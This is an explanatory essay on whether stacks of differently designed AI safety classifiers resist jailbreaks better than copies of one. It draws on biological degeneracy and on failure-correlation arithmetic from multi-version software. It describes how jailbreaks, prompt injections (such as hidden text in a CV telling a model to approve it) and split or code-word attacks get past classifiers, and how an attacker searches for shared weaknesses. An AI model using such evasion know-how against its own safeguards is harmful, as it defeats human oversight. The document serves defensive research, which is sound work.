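# Do different safety classifiers resist a jailbreak better than copies of one model? The biological idea of degeneracy put to the test

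## Safety classifiers, the attacks on them, and the question

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange with an AI system is harmful. Companies train the large language models behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to refuse dangerous requests, but the models still answer some of them. The companies therefore add classifiers, often several at once, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Biologists use the term degeneracy for structurally different parts doing the same job, and they think it makes organisms more robust than having copies of one part would. The claim that different classifiers are likewise more robust than copies of one is newer and has been tested far less.

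### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, for instance by asking the model to play a character with no scruples. Others come from an automated search, or from a second language model that writes and revises attempts until one works. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists all three. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) worry most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field such as chemical weapons. A jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous, because a novice trying to make such a weapon would need correct help at many steps and could not check the answers.

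A single reported jailbreak can have large consequences. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable, and Anthropic temporarily suspended it for all customers to comply. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the government reportedly acted because of a warning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards.

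In a prompt injection, the victim is often the user, because someone else has planted instructions in material the model reads for them, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so. The weakness is fundamental because a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence that contains both instructions and data, and nothing in the model marks where the instructions stop and the data begins.

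Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that even a perfectly safe model could follow an injected instruction, because the instruction may be a legitimate request, such as forwarding an email. A classifier trained to spot dangerous chemistry therefore can't be expected to flag an injection, and developers build detectors specifically for injections.

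### Where a classifier sits

*SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts them by whether they act before the protected model runs, while it runs, or after it has answered. An input classifier reads the prompt and can stop it from reaching the model. An output classifier reads the answer. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier updates its score after every token, so it can cut off a reply partway through. In Anthropic's live product, the charge for a blocked request depends on whether the block came before or after Claude began to respond.

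Classifiers in both positions can miss attacks. An attacker can scatter pieces of a harmful request through innocent-looking text, or ask for an answer in code words that make sense only when read with the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found both kinds of attack against the older design and replaced its two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. People paid to attack the new system found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. That roughly halves the rate, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, but two is a small number to base a rate on, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

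The remaining place for a classifier is inside the protected model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the words.

### Four kinds of classifier

Classifiers also differ in how they label text. Some are built on an encoder, a compact language model that turns text into numbers but does not generate text. Developers add a final layer that maps the numbers to a label, then fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of attacks and harmless text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) cites a version of the encoder DeBERTa that the security company ProtectAI fine-tuned to detect prompt injections and published in 2024.

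A generative guard model is a text-generating model, often with billions of parameters, fine-tuned to write a verdict such as "unsafe". Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a current example. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guard models on English and Chinese prompts using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model both catches harmful text and leaves harmless text alone. The version of Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters scored 88, and the version with 0.6 billion scored 85. The first Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, has 7 billion parameters but scored 40, so size explains little of the difference between these models.

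Some guard models differ more than others. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) covers four: MD-Judge, built on Mistral; ShieldGemma, built on Google's Gemma; Aegis, built on Meta's Llama 3; and Meta's own Llama Guard 3. Stacking Aegis on Llama Guard therefore combines two models that were fine-tuned on different data but share much of their ancestry.

The simplest probe is linear: it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. Because the protected model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Google uses probes on Gemini to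 detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes performed about as well as full Gemini models prompted to do the same job. They had to redesign existing probes, which were trained on short texts and did badly on long ones.

Statistical filters need no examples of attacks at all. The standard one measures perplexity, roughly how badly a language model predicts the text. *SALLIE* (2026) implements it with GPT-2, a small and old model, and scores a text of $n$ tokens by the average improbability of each token given those before it:

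$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Such a filter can catch the gibberish strings that some automated searches produce, but fluent attacks can get past it. When Shi and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of harmless text, their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Stacks and how to score them

A stack is several safeguards applied to the same traffic. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tests a stack of seven, including a likelihood filter, an 8-billion-parameter guard model and two probes. Under the veto rule, a stack blocks an input if any member flags it, so an attack has to get past them all. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a different rule. A probe scores all traffic and sends the most suspicious inputs, about 5.5% of the total, to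 a larger classifier. A weighted sum of the two scores then determines whether the system blocks the input, so a very low score from one member can cancel a high score from the other.

Sharma and colleagues justify layering safeguards with the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which every slice has holes but nothing gets through the stack unless the holes line up. Alotaibi and Ahmed object that people who recommend stacking infer that safeguards fail on different cases from how dissimilar they look, without measuring it. The relevant measure is the failure correlation, which is how strongly two safeguards tend to fail on the same cases. NIST warns that a detector may share failures even with the model it monitors.

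The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past the defence and obtain a harmful result. Some studies count any attempt that gets past the defence. *BELLS-O* (2026), for instance, tests whether a detector flags a jailbreak, regardless of the jailbreak's effect on any particular model. The difference matters because disguising an attack can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

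The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that a safeguard blocks. A classifier typically produces a score and its operator picks the threshold, so the operator can lower the attack success rate by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic blocks some fairly innocent requests to be safe. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. By its own account, the company blocked almost all biology questions to the model at launch. Elsewhere, operators accept very few false alarms. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Cunningham and colleagues considered too many; their own system flagged 0.05%.

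An attack transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. *BELLS-O* leaves out prompts found by automated search on the ground that they are specific to the model on which the search ran, but NIST notes that some of them transfer, even from open models to closed ones. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has adjusted to the particular defence it faces. In tests by Shi and colleagues, injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time when transferred to Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. Adaptive attacks made for Gemini 2.5 then succeeded 95% of the time in a calendar task and 54% in an email task. The test sets differed, but the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason, and Shi and colleagues say that the 18% alone would have misled them.

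### The question, and three kinds of attack

Given the same budget of computation and false alarms, does a stack of different classifiers let through fewer attacks than a stack of copies?

A fair test has to match the stacks on both false alarms and computation. Suppose two members of a veto stack each flag 0.1% of harmless inputs. Together they flag 0.2% if they never err on the same input, and 0.1% if they always do. Different classifiers therefore tend to raise more false alarms in total than copies do, and their thresholds have to be raised until the totals match. Matching computation can instead favor the mixed stack. A guard model with a probe uses hardly more computation than the guard model alone, whereas two guard models use twice as much, so a mixed stack may win at equal computation simply because one of its members needs very little.

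The answer may also change with the attacker. In the simplest case, the attacker makes one fixed attack against one member and every other member sees the same prompt, so the result depends on whether the attack transfers. Alotaibi and Ahmed call the corresponding quantity prompt-level co-failure, which is how often two safeguards fail on the same input. A mixed stack should appear most resistant in this case, because the attacker hasn't tried to beat the other members.

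An attacker who adapts to each safeguard in turn writes a new prompt for each one, but always for the same harmful request. This test shows which requests an attacker can get past each safeguard separately, which Alotaibi and Ahmed call behaviour-level co-vulnerability. It does not show whether any single prompt would get past the whole stack. For example, a prompt written to pass a likelihood filter is fluent, but fluency does not help it pass a classifier that responds to meaning. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work confused the two results, measuring separate attacks but describing the safeguards as failing on the same inputs.

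An attacker who adapts to the whole stack needs one prompt that passes every member. Such prompts may be far rarer than the results for separate members suggest. Members that run in sequence can also alter the text that later members receive, so neither of the other two measurements predicts the outcome. This case matters most to anyone defending a real product against a determined attacker, and it takes the most resources to test.

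### Why exact copies add nothing

Adding a second copy of a classifier with the same weights provides almost no extra protection against jailbreaks. A trained classifier with weights $\theta$ is a fixed function that gives an input $x$ a score $s_\theta(x)$ and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A second copy computes the same score, so if a share $p$ of attacks gets past one copy, the same share gets past any number of copies, whatever method the attacker uses. The false alarm rate doesn't change either, and the second copy doubles the computation. Some guard models generate their output partly at random, and rounding can differ between machines, so copies may occasionally disagree about an input that scores very close to the threshold. An attacker can avoid this by looking for a prompt that scores well below the threshold.

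Copies protect against machine failures, which don't depend on the wording of a prompt. If two servers fail independently and each is down 1% of the time, both are down only 0.01% of the time. This protection doesn't extend to errors in software the copies share. During the tests by Sharma and colleagues, a software error let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. A second copy connected to the same software would have flagged the same answer, and the same tokens would still have got through.

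The argument requires identical input as well as identical weights. Cunningham and colleagues used their input classifier as the exchange classifier without special retraining. The same weights can give different verdicts on a conversation if one instance reads only the prompt and the other also reads the answer. One member of Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack also varies the input to a single model, sending it several slightly garbled versions of a prompt and taking a vote.

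The serious alternative to a diverse stack is therefore a stack of retrained copies. To make a retrained copy, the developer keeps the same design but repeats some or all of the training with a new random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. The copy ends up with different weights, so it can make different errors. Kramár and colleagues saw enough variation between seeds, particularly among nonlinear probes, to make it worthwhile to train many and keep the best. Retrained copies are also easy to make, since the developer already has the code and the data. If disagreement between two seeds of one classifier is as useful as disagreement between two classifiers of different design, there is no benefit in adding the second design.

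## Degeneracy in biology: different parts, the same job

Organisms often keep working after losing a part because another part can take over. The replacement may be a copy of the lost part or a different part that can do the same job. The second case is called degeneracy. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001) that biologists had overlooked how common degeneracy is, from genes to nervous systems.

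The word "degeneracy" comes from physics and has nothing to do with decay. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, gives the example of two electron orbitals in the hydrogen atom that have different shapes but the same energy. A magnetic or electric field makes their energies differ. Degenerate parts in biology similarly look interchangeable until conditions change.

*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a review of the immune system, uses boats to illustrate the difference between redundancy, such as having two engines, and degeneracy, such as having both sails and oars. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines, but a boat with sails and oars can still be rowed when there is no wind.

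Redundancy lets a jellyfish lose some of its pacemaker cells and keep swimming, because many of them generate the same swimming rhythm. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, says that redundancy protects against "more of the same" variations, in which a part breaks or demand for its output rises. For a safety classifier, the equivalents are server failures and surges in traffic, and copies of the model handle both.

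Later definitions require more than different parts doing the same job. In *Networked buffering*, Whitacre and Bender (2010) require each degenerate part to have several functions and to share only some of them with the others. Safety classifiers arguably do not meet this definition, because each has one job and they differ in the inputs on which they do it well. They fit the original definition, but the difference between the definitions affects how much of the theory applies to them.

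### Codons, antibodies and neural circuits

The standard example is the genetic code. Genes specify proteins in three-letter units called codons. *Maximal Genetic Code Symmetry Is a Physicochemical Purine–Pyrimidine Symmetry Language* reports 61 codons for 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Serine, for example, has six codons, and a gene can use any of them and still specify the same protein.

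The six codons stop being equivalent when serine runs short. *A novel regulation on the developmental checkpoint protein Sda* describes experiments on the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* that tracked ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, as they read genetic messages. Under serine starvation, the ribosomes often paused at the four similarly spelled serine codons that begin with UC, but not at the two that begin with AG. *The Rare Codon AGA Is Involved in Regulation of Pyoluteorin Biosynthesis* recounts a comparable effect that Subramaniam and colleagues saw in another bacterium, *E. coli*. Rare codons in the gene for a fluorescent protein had no obvious effect on how fast well-fed cells made the protein, but a significant effect in starved cells. Tests on well-fed cells alone would have missed this difference between the codons.

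Antibodies are proteins that bind to foreign molecules, and the immune system makes a huge variety of them. Whitacre and Bender point out that each immune receptor can recognise many molecules, and many receptors can recognise each molecule. Two antibodies with different structures may therefore bind to the same virus, perhaps at different places on its surface. If a mutation changes one of those places, one antibody may stop binding, however many copies of it there are, while the other still works.

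The best-known case in neuroscience is the pyloric rhythm, which a small circuit of neurons generates in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Prinz, Bucher and Marder modelled this circuit on a computer in 2004. Bernard reproduces two of their models that fire in nearly the same pattern, although their synapses and ion channels (the pores that carry current across a cell's membrane) are very different. Recordings from real animals also show different circuits producing the same rhythm. These differences become apparent when the temperature rises. Haddad and Marder reported in 2018 that the rhythm then stays stable in some animals but not in others.

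The crab example offers only limited support for stacking, because the different circuits belong to different animals. A crab whose rhythm fails in the heat can't use another crab's circuit. This variety protects the population, since some animals survive, and its closest equivalent in AI is several companies each using a different classifier. Bernard suggests that a single circuit could lose one type of ion channel and shift to the other configuration, but offers this as an illustration, not an experimental result. The antibodies are a better model for a stack, because one body contains many of them at once and they are all exposed to the same virus.

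### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999), Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman turned both ideas into quantities. Their starting point is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a part $A$ and an output $O$,

$$MI(A;O) = H(A) + H(O) - H(A,O)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. $H(A,O)$ is the uncertainty about the two taken together, which is smaller than the sum of the separate uncertainties if they are related.

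Mutual information does not show which of two things influences the other. Tononi and colleagues therefore injected random noise into some of a system's parts and measured how much information those parts then shared with the output. A superscript $P$, for perturbation, marks these measurements. For a system $X$ of $n$ parts, the redundancy formula, which Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) restate in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, is

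$$R(X;O) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} MI^P(X_j;O) - MI^P(X;O)$$

The sum adds up the information that each part alone shares with the output. The last term is the information that the whole system shares with the output. If the parts duplicate each other, the sum counts the same information more than once and exceeds the last term by $R$.

Degeneracy takes account of groups of parts as well as single ones. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give it as

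$$D(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\left\langle MI^P(X_j^k;O)\right\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^P(X;O)\right]$$

Here $X_j^k$ is a group of $k$ parts, and the angle brackets mean an average over all groups of that size. The term with $k/n$ is the information such a group would share with the output if information grew in proportion to the number of parts. $D$ is large when small groups have much more than their proportional share. An equivalent form divides the system in two in every possible way and averages how much the two sides' information overlaps.

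In a toy example without noise, the output consists of independent on/off signals worth one bit each, and each part reveals two of them. If parts A and B are copies, both reveal signals 1 and 2, so each part has 2 bits and the system has 2 in total. Redundancy is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If A reveals signals 1 and 2 while B reveals 2 and 3, the total is 3 bits and redundancy falls to 1. If B reveals 3 and 4, the total is 4 bits and redundancy is 0.

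With only two parts, degeneracy is always exactly half of redundancy. At $k=1$ the formula gives the average of the two parts' information minus half the total, and at $k=2$ it gives zero. The copies therefore get the highest degeneracy score, and only the total information shows that they do less than the overlapping pair. The two measures separate in larger systems. Take four parts arranged in a ring, revealing signals 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1:

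| System | Total information (bits) | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two overlapping parts | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two separate parts | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Four overlapping parts in a ring | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Four separate parts | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The ring now scores higher than the copies on degeneracy and lower on redundancy. It can lose any one part and still cover every signal, and it covers twice as many signals as the four copies do.

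The measure is hard to use in practice. Kocaoglu and Alexander worked with networks of 10 on/off elements, but a network of 100 has $2^{100}$ possible states, about $10^{30}$, which is too many for any simulation to visit. They also found that some individual runs gave negative values, which have an unclear biological meaning. Networks with isolated elements whose activity never changed gave misleadingly high values.

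The formula would also be a poor way to score a stack of classifiers. A stack outputs a single decision to block or allow, which carries at most one bit of information. For a given total amount of information, the formula gives the highest score to a stack in which each member's verdict alone determines the decision, as it does with exact copies. The failure correlation is closer to what an operator needs to know.

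### How differences produce robustness

The basic argument is that parts with overlapping functions can cover for one another when one is lost, as redundant parts also can. Because degenerate parts also differ in structure, they differ in what disables them, so a single disturbance is less likely to disable them all. Whitacre and Bender include "a perturbation or attack" among these disturbances, and compare the benefit to that of investing in varied assets or combining different models in machine learning.

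They also call this account simplistic and propose a further mechanism, which they name networked buffering. Suppose one worker can do jobs X and Y, and a second can do Y and Z. The first is idle because nobody needs X, and the second is busy with Y. If demand for Z rises, the second worker can switch to Z and the first can take over Y. Spare capacity for X has then helped with Z, although neither worker can do both X and Z. Chains of such switches can run through a large system if the workers' skills overlap only partly. If some workers can do only X and Y and the rest only Z and W, spare capacity stays within each group.

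A stack of classifiers has no counterpart to this. Its members have fixed weights, so none can take on a new job, and under the veto rule they all check every input, so none is held in reserve. Only the two-step argument applies to them, and Whitacre and Bender consider that part of the theory ordinary.

### How good the evidence is

Most of the direct evidence that degeneracy beats redundancy comes from computer simulations of networked buffering. Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Degeneracy*, simulated systems of proteins that contribute to an organism's traits. Each protein could contribute to at most two traits and had a fixed amount to give. In the redundant systems, groups of proteins could affect exactly the same traits, while in the degenerate systems, different proteins overlapped only partially, if at all. The proteins' total ability was the same in both, which made the comparison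 fair, and comparisons of classifier stacks need a similar control. Whitacre and Bender then disabled genes or changed the environment's demands, let the proteins redistribute their contributions, and checked whether the traits still met the demands.

The degenerate systems coped better with changes in the environment, and their lead grew with the size of the change. They also survived more combinations of disabled genes, and this advantage grew with the size of the system. But the model is very simple, because proteins' effects add up, genes don't regulate each other, and the population is a single organism. More importantly for classifiers, the proteins recover by redistributing their contributions, which the members of a stack can't do. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about stacks, even if they are right about proteins.

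Degeneracy is common in real organisms, but how much robustness it provides is much less clear. Whitacre and Bender report that more than half of genes' robustness to mutation is thought to come from the combined action of different parts rather than from duplicate genes. But that category, distributed robustness, is broader than degeneracy. Whitacre says that degeneracy's total contribution is unknown, and lists whether it is a primary source of robustness in biology as an open question. Nobody has made a comparable estimate outside genetics. One obstacle is that experiments usually disable one gene and measure one trait, so they would miss compensation spread over many parts.

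Degeneracy also can't compensate for every loss. Bernard notes that some components, such as the proteins in ribosomes, are indispensable however the rest are rearranged. New parts can introduce weaknesses, but Whitacre argues that evolution could still favour them if the conditions they protect against are more frequent and damaging than those they make worse.

### Three predictions for classifiers

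If the two-step argument holds for safety classifiers, different classifiers should agree on plain jailbreaks, with each catching most of them by itself. Degeneracy requires parts that can do the same job, so an injection detector and a chemistry classifier don't qualify. Neither does a guard model that misses most attacks, however unusual its design. Agreement shows only that the classifiers being compared do the same job. It can't show that degeneracy is useful, since copies agree even more.

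An attack made for one classifier should also usually fail on the others. Suppose an attacker adjusts a set of prompts until all of them get past classifier A, and let $q$ be the share that also get past classifier B. If B is an exact copy of A, $q$ is 1. If B's weaknesses are unrelated to A's, adjusting the prompts to beat A doesn't help against B, and $q$ is the share of similar but unadjusted prompts that B misses. If the theory is right, $q$ for different classifiers should be closer to that lower share than to 1.

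$q$ can fall only so far, because some weaknesses come from the job itself, whichever part does it. Any classifier that reads only the answer, whether an encoder or a large generative model, lacks the information to catch the code-word attacks that led Cunningham and colleagues to build their exchange classifier. Differences in what classifiers read can therefore matter as much as differences in how they work.

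The third prediction is that closely related classifiers should fail against the same attacks. The value of $q$ should be 1 for exact copies, lower for retrained copies, lower still for models fine-tuned from a common ancestor, and lowest for classifiers of different families. The serine codons follow this pattern under starvation, when the four UC codons cause pauses together. Whitacre's account of how degeneracy arises gives a reason to expect it. Some degenerate parts begin as copies, as when a gene duplicates and the two versions slowly diverge, so they may keep many of the same weaknesses. Others have separate origins and come to do the same job under similar pressures.

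Components with separate origins can still share weaknesses, though. Whitacre adds that constraints on development can push dissimilar components in similar directions, and training two unrelated architectures on the same examples might do the same to classifiers. It is unclear from the theory whether relatedness in architecture, ancestry, training data or input matters most. In the biological cases, the answer depends on the disturbance. The differences between the codons matter when serine is scarce, and those between the crabs' circuits matter when the water warms. Finding out which differences matter for classifiers requires testing them with attacks.

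The hardest test of these predictions is a comparison with retrained copies. The theory holds only if $q$ is clearly lower between different designs, such as an encoder and a probe, than between two copies of one classifier trained with different seeds.

### From disturbances to attackers

Degeneracy theory concerns disturbances in general, and most of its examples involve heat, starvation, mutation or the loss of a part. These disturbances don't seek out a system's weak point. In Whitacre and Bender's 2009 model, every change is equally probable. Pathogens, which evolve ways around the defences they meet, are closer to jailbreakers, but the argument for degeneracy doesn't depend on them.

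The benefit may not hold against an intelligent attacker. If one input in a million gets past every classifier in a stack, the stack gives excellent protection against random disturbances. But an attacker needs to find only one such input and can then reuse it until someone fixes the weakness. Protection against an attacker therefore depends on how much work the search takes. A stack of different classifiers could have very few joint weaknesses and still make them easy to find, for instance if the attacker can see from each classifier's score whether the last change to the prompt helped.

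Whitacre discusses highly optimised tolerance, a theory that suggests why this could be serious. It holds that evolution makes organisms robust to common disturbances in ways that leave them exposed to rarer ones, which can be devastating. That may be a good trade for an organism, because it seldom meets the rarer disturbances. Developers who choose a stack for its performance on known attacks could make the same trade without noticing, but an attacker who finds the weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

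## The arithmetic of combined detectors

An attack gets past a veto stack of two detectors only if both miss it. How often that happens depends on each detector's own miss rate and on how many of their misses fall on the same attacks. Let $M_1$ be 1 if the first detector misses a randomly drawn attack and 0 if it catches it, and define $M_2$ in the same way for the second. The average of $M_1$ is the miss rate $p_1$. The product $M_1M_2$ is 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

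$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \operatorname{cov}(M_1,M_2)$$

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give this equation for two programs that do the same job. The failure correlation φ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no variable with average $p$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Therefore

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

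If each detector misses 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09. The share of attacks that both miss is then 1% if their failures are independent, 5.5% if φ is 0.5, and 10% if they are copies, for which φ is 1. Even a φ of 0.1 nearly doubles the share, from 1% to 1.9%.

Assuming independence is a worse mistake when the detectors are good. If each misses 1% of attacks, 0.01% would get past both under independence, but at φ = 0.5 the figure is 0.505%, about 50 times as many.

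A low φ can also mislead when the miss rates differ. Suppose one detector misses 10% of attacks and the other 1%. The highest possible φ is then 0.30, and at that value the weaker detector misses everything the stronger one misses. Adding the weaker detector catches no additional attacks, even though 0.30 looks like a weak correlation.

With three detectors, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all three miss the same attack. If each misses 10% of attacks and every pair has a φ of 0.5, the share that all three miss can be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted for a similar reason that a single correlation coefficient could describe how several programs fail together. They based their analysis on how hard each input is instead.

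### Difficulty models

Eckhardt and Lee were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs to the same specification. The system runs all the programs on each input and takes a vote. Engineers hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would produce programs that failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programs that such teams might write, and defined $\theta(x)$ as the share that would fail on input $x$. For classifiers, the population is every retrained copy that one design and training set could produce, and $\theta(x)$ is the share of those copies that miss attack $x$. Two copies drawn at random both miss that attack with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over attacks, the joint miss rate is

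$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. Variance can't be negative, so versions of one kind never do better on average than independence predicts, and they match it only if every attack is equally hard. When attacks differ in difficulty, a miss by the first copy is evidence that the attack is hard, which makes a miss by the second more likely.

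The effect can be small. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% that independence predicts. The effect can also be very large. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, no program fails on the input that makes up 99% of use, but between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of four rare inputs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and a randomly chosen pair fails together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as independence predicts.

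Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions made by two different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. One version of each kind fail together with probability

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

If the attacks that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the mixed pair misses fewer attacks than it would if A and B missed attacks independently.

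Suppose attacks come in two equally common types. Design A misses 18% of type 1 and 2% of type 2, while design B does the reverse. Design C misses 10% of both. Every design therefore misses 10% overall, but the pairs differ:

| Pair | Both miss, type 1 | Both miss, type 2 | Both miss, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and an exact copy | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| A and a retrained copy | 3.24% | 0.04% | 1.64% |
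| A and C | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1% |
| A and B | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

Designs A and B together are a mathematical example of degeneracy. They do the same job equally well on average but fail under different conditions, much as a shortage of serine stalls ribosomes at some serine codons and not at others. The formula doesn't include the detectors' structure, so if an encoder and a probe are equally likely to miss each attack, pairing them is no better than pairing two retrained encoders.

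A mixed pair is never worse than the average of the two same-design pairs. The square of $\theta_A-\theta_B$ can't be negative, and expanding it gives

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[\theta_A^2]+E[\theta_B^2]\right)$$

A mixed pair can still miss more attacks than two copies of the better design. If A misses 5% of every type of attack and B misses 20% overall, two retrained copies of A jointly miss 0.25%, while A and B jointly miss 1%, however different B is. Littlewood and Miller proved that larger veto stacks with equally good designs do best when they use every available design and spread the members evenly. For example, five members from three designs should be split AABBC rather than AAABC.

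These results are averages over all the versions that might have been made, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Software engineers could seldom measure $\theta$, because they would have needed many programs for the same job. Classifier developers can measure it more easily, by training twenty copies of a probe with different seeds and counting how many miss each attack.

### When the attacker chooses the input

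The joint miss rate depends on the mix of attacks as well as on the detectors. Suppose nine tenths of the test set for A and B is now easy attacks that neither ever misses. Each detector then misses 1% overall, and both miss 0.036%. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 0.01%. The same detectors that did better than independence on the hard attacks now have a joint miss rate more than three times what independence would give. A φ measured on one set of attacks may therefore be wrong for another, even in its sign.

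An attacker can choose the mix of attack types. One who uses only type 1 gets past A and a retrained copy 3.24% of the time, but past A and B only 0.36% of the time. The mixed pair's advantage grows from about 4.6 times to 9 times because B is strong against type 1 attacks, which A is weak at detecting.

But an attacker faces two fixed classifiers, not random draws from a population. Littlewood and colleagues note that once two versions are fixed, a given input either always makes both fail or never does. The average rate then determines only how long a random search takes. An attacker who tries random attacks needs about 10 attempts on average to get past exact copies of A, 61 at the average rate for retrained copies, and 278 at the rate for A and B. After that, the same prompt works every time. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts.

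A weakness that both designs share hardly affects the average miss rate. If one attack in 10,000 is of a third type that both always miss, the joint miss rate of A and B rises from 0.36% to 0.37%, but an attacker who knows about the third type succeeds every time.

### Testing independence with real programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. All 27 programs passed 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from a trusted reference program's.

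Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Because the surrounding algorithms differed, this mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs too. The different algorithms changed how often the weakness caused failures, but they did not give the programs separate weaknesses.

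Littlewood and colleagues point out that majority votes among three of the experiment's programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The experiment therefore doesn't justify avoiding N-version programming, although many people cited it as a reason to do so.

AI has made such experiments much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the agent helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs had some failures,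 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%). The most common shared mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them.

Majority votes of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so voting improved on them much less.

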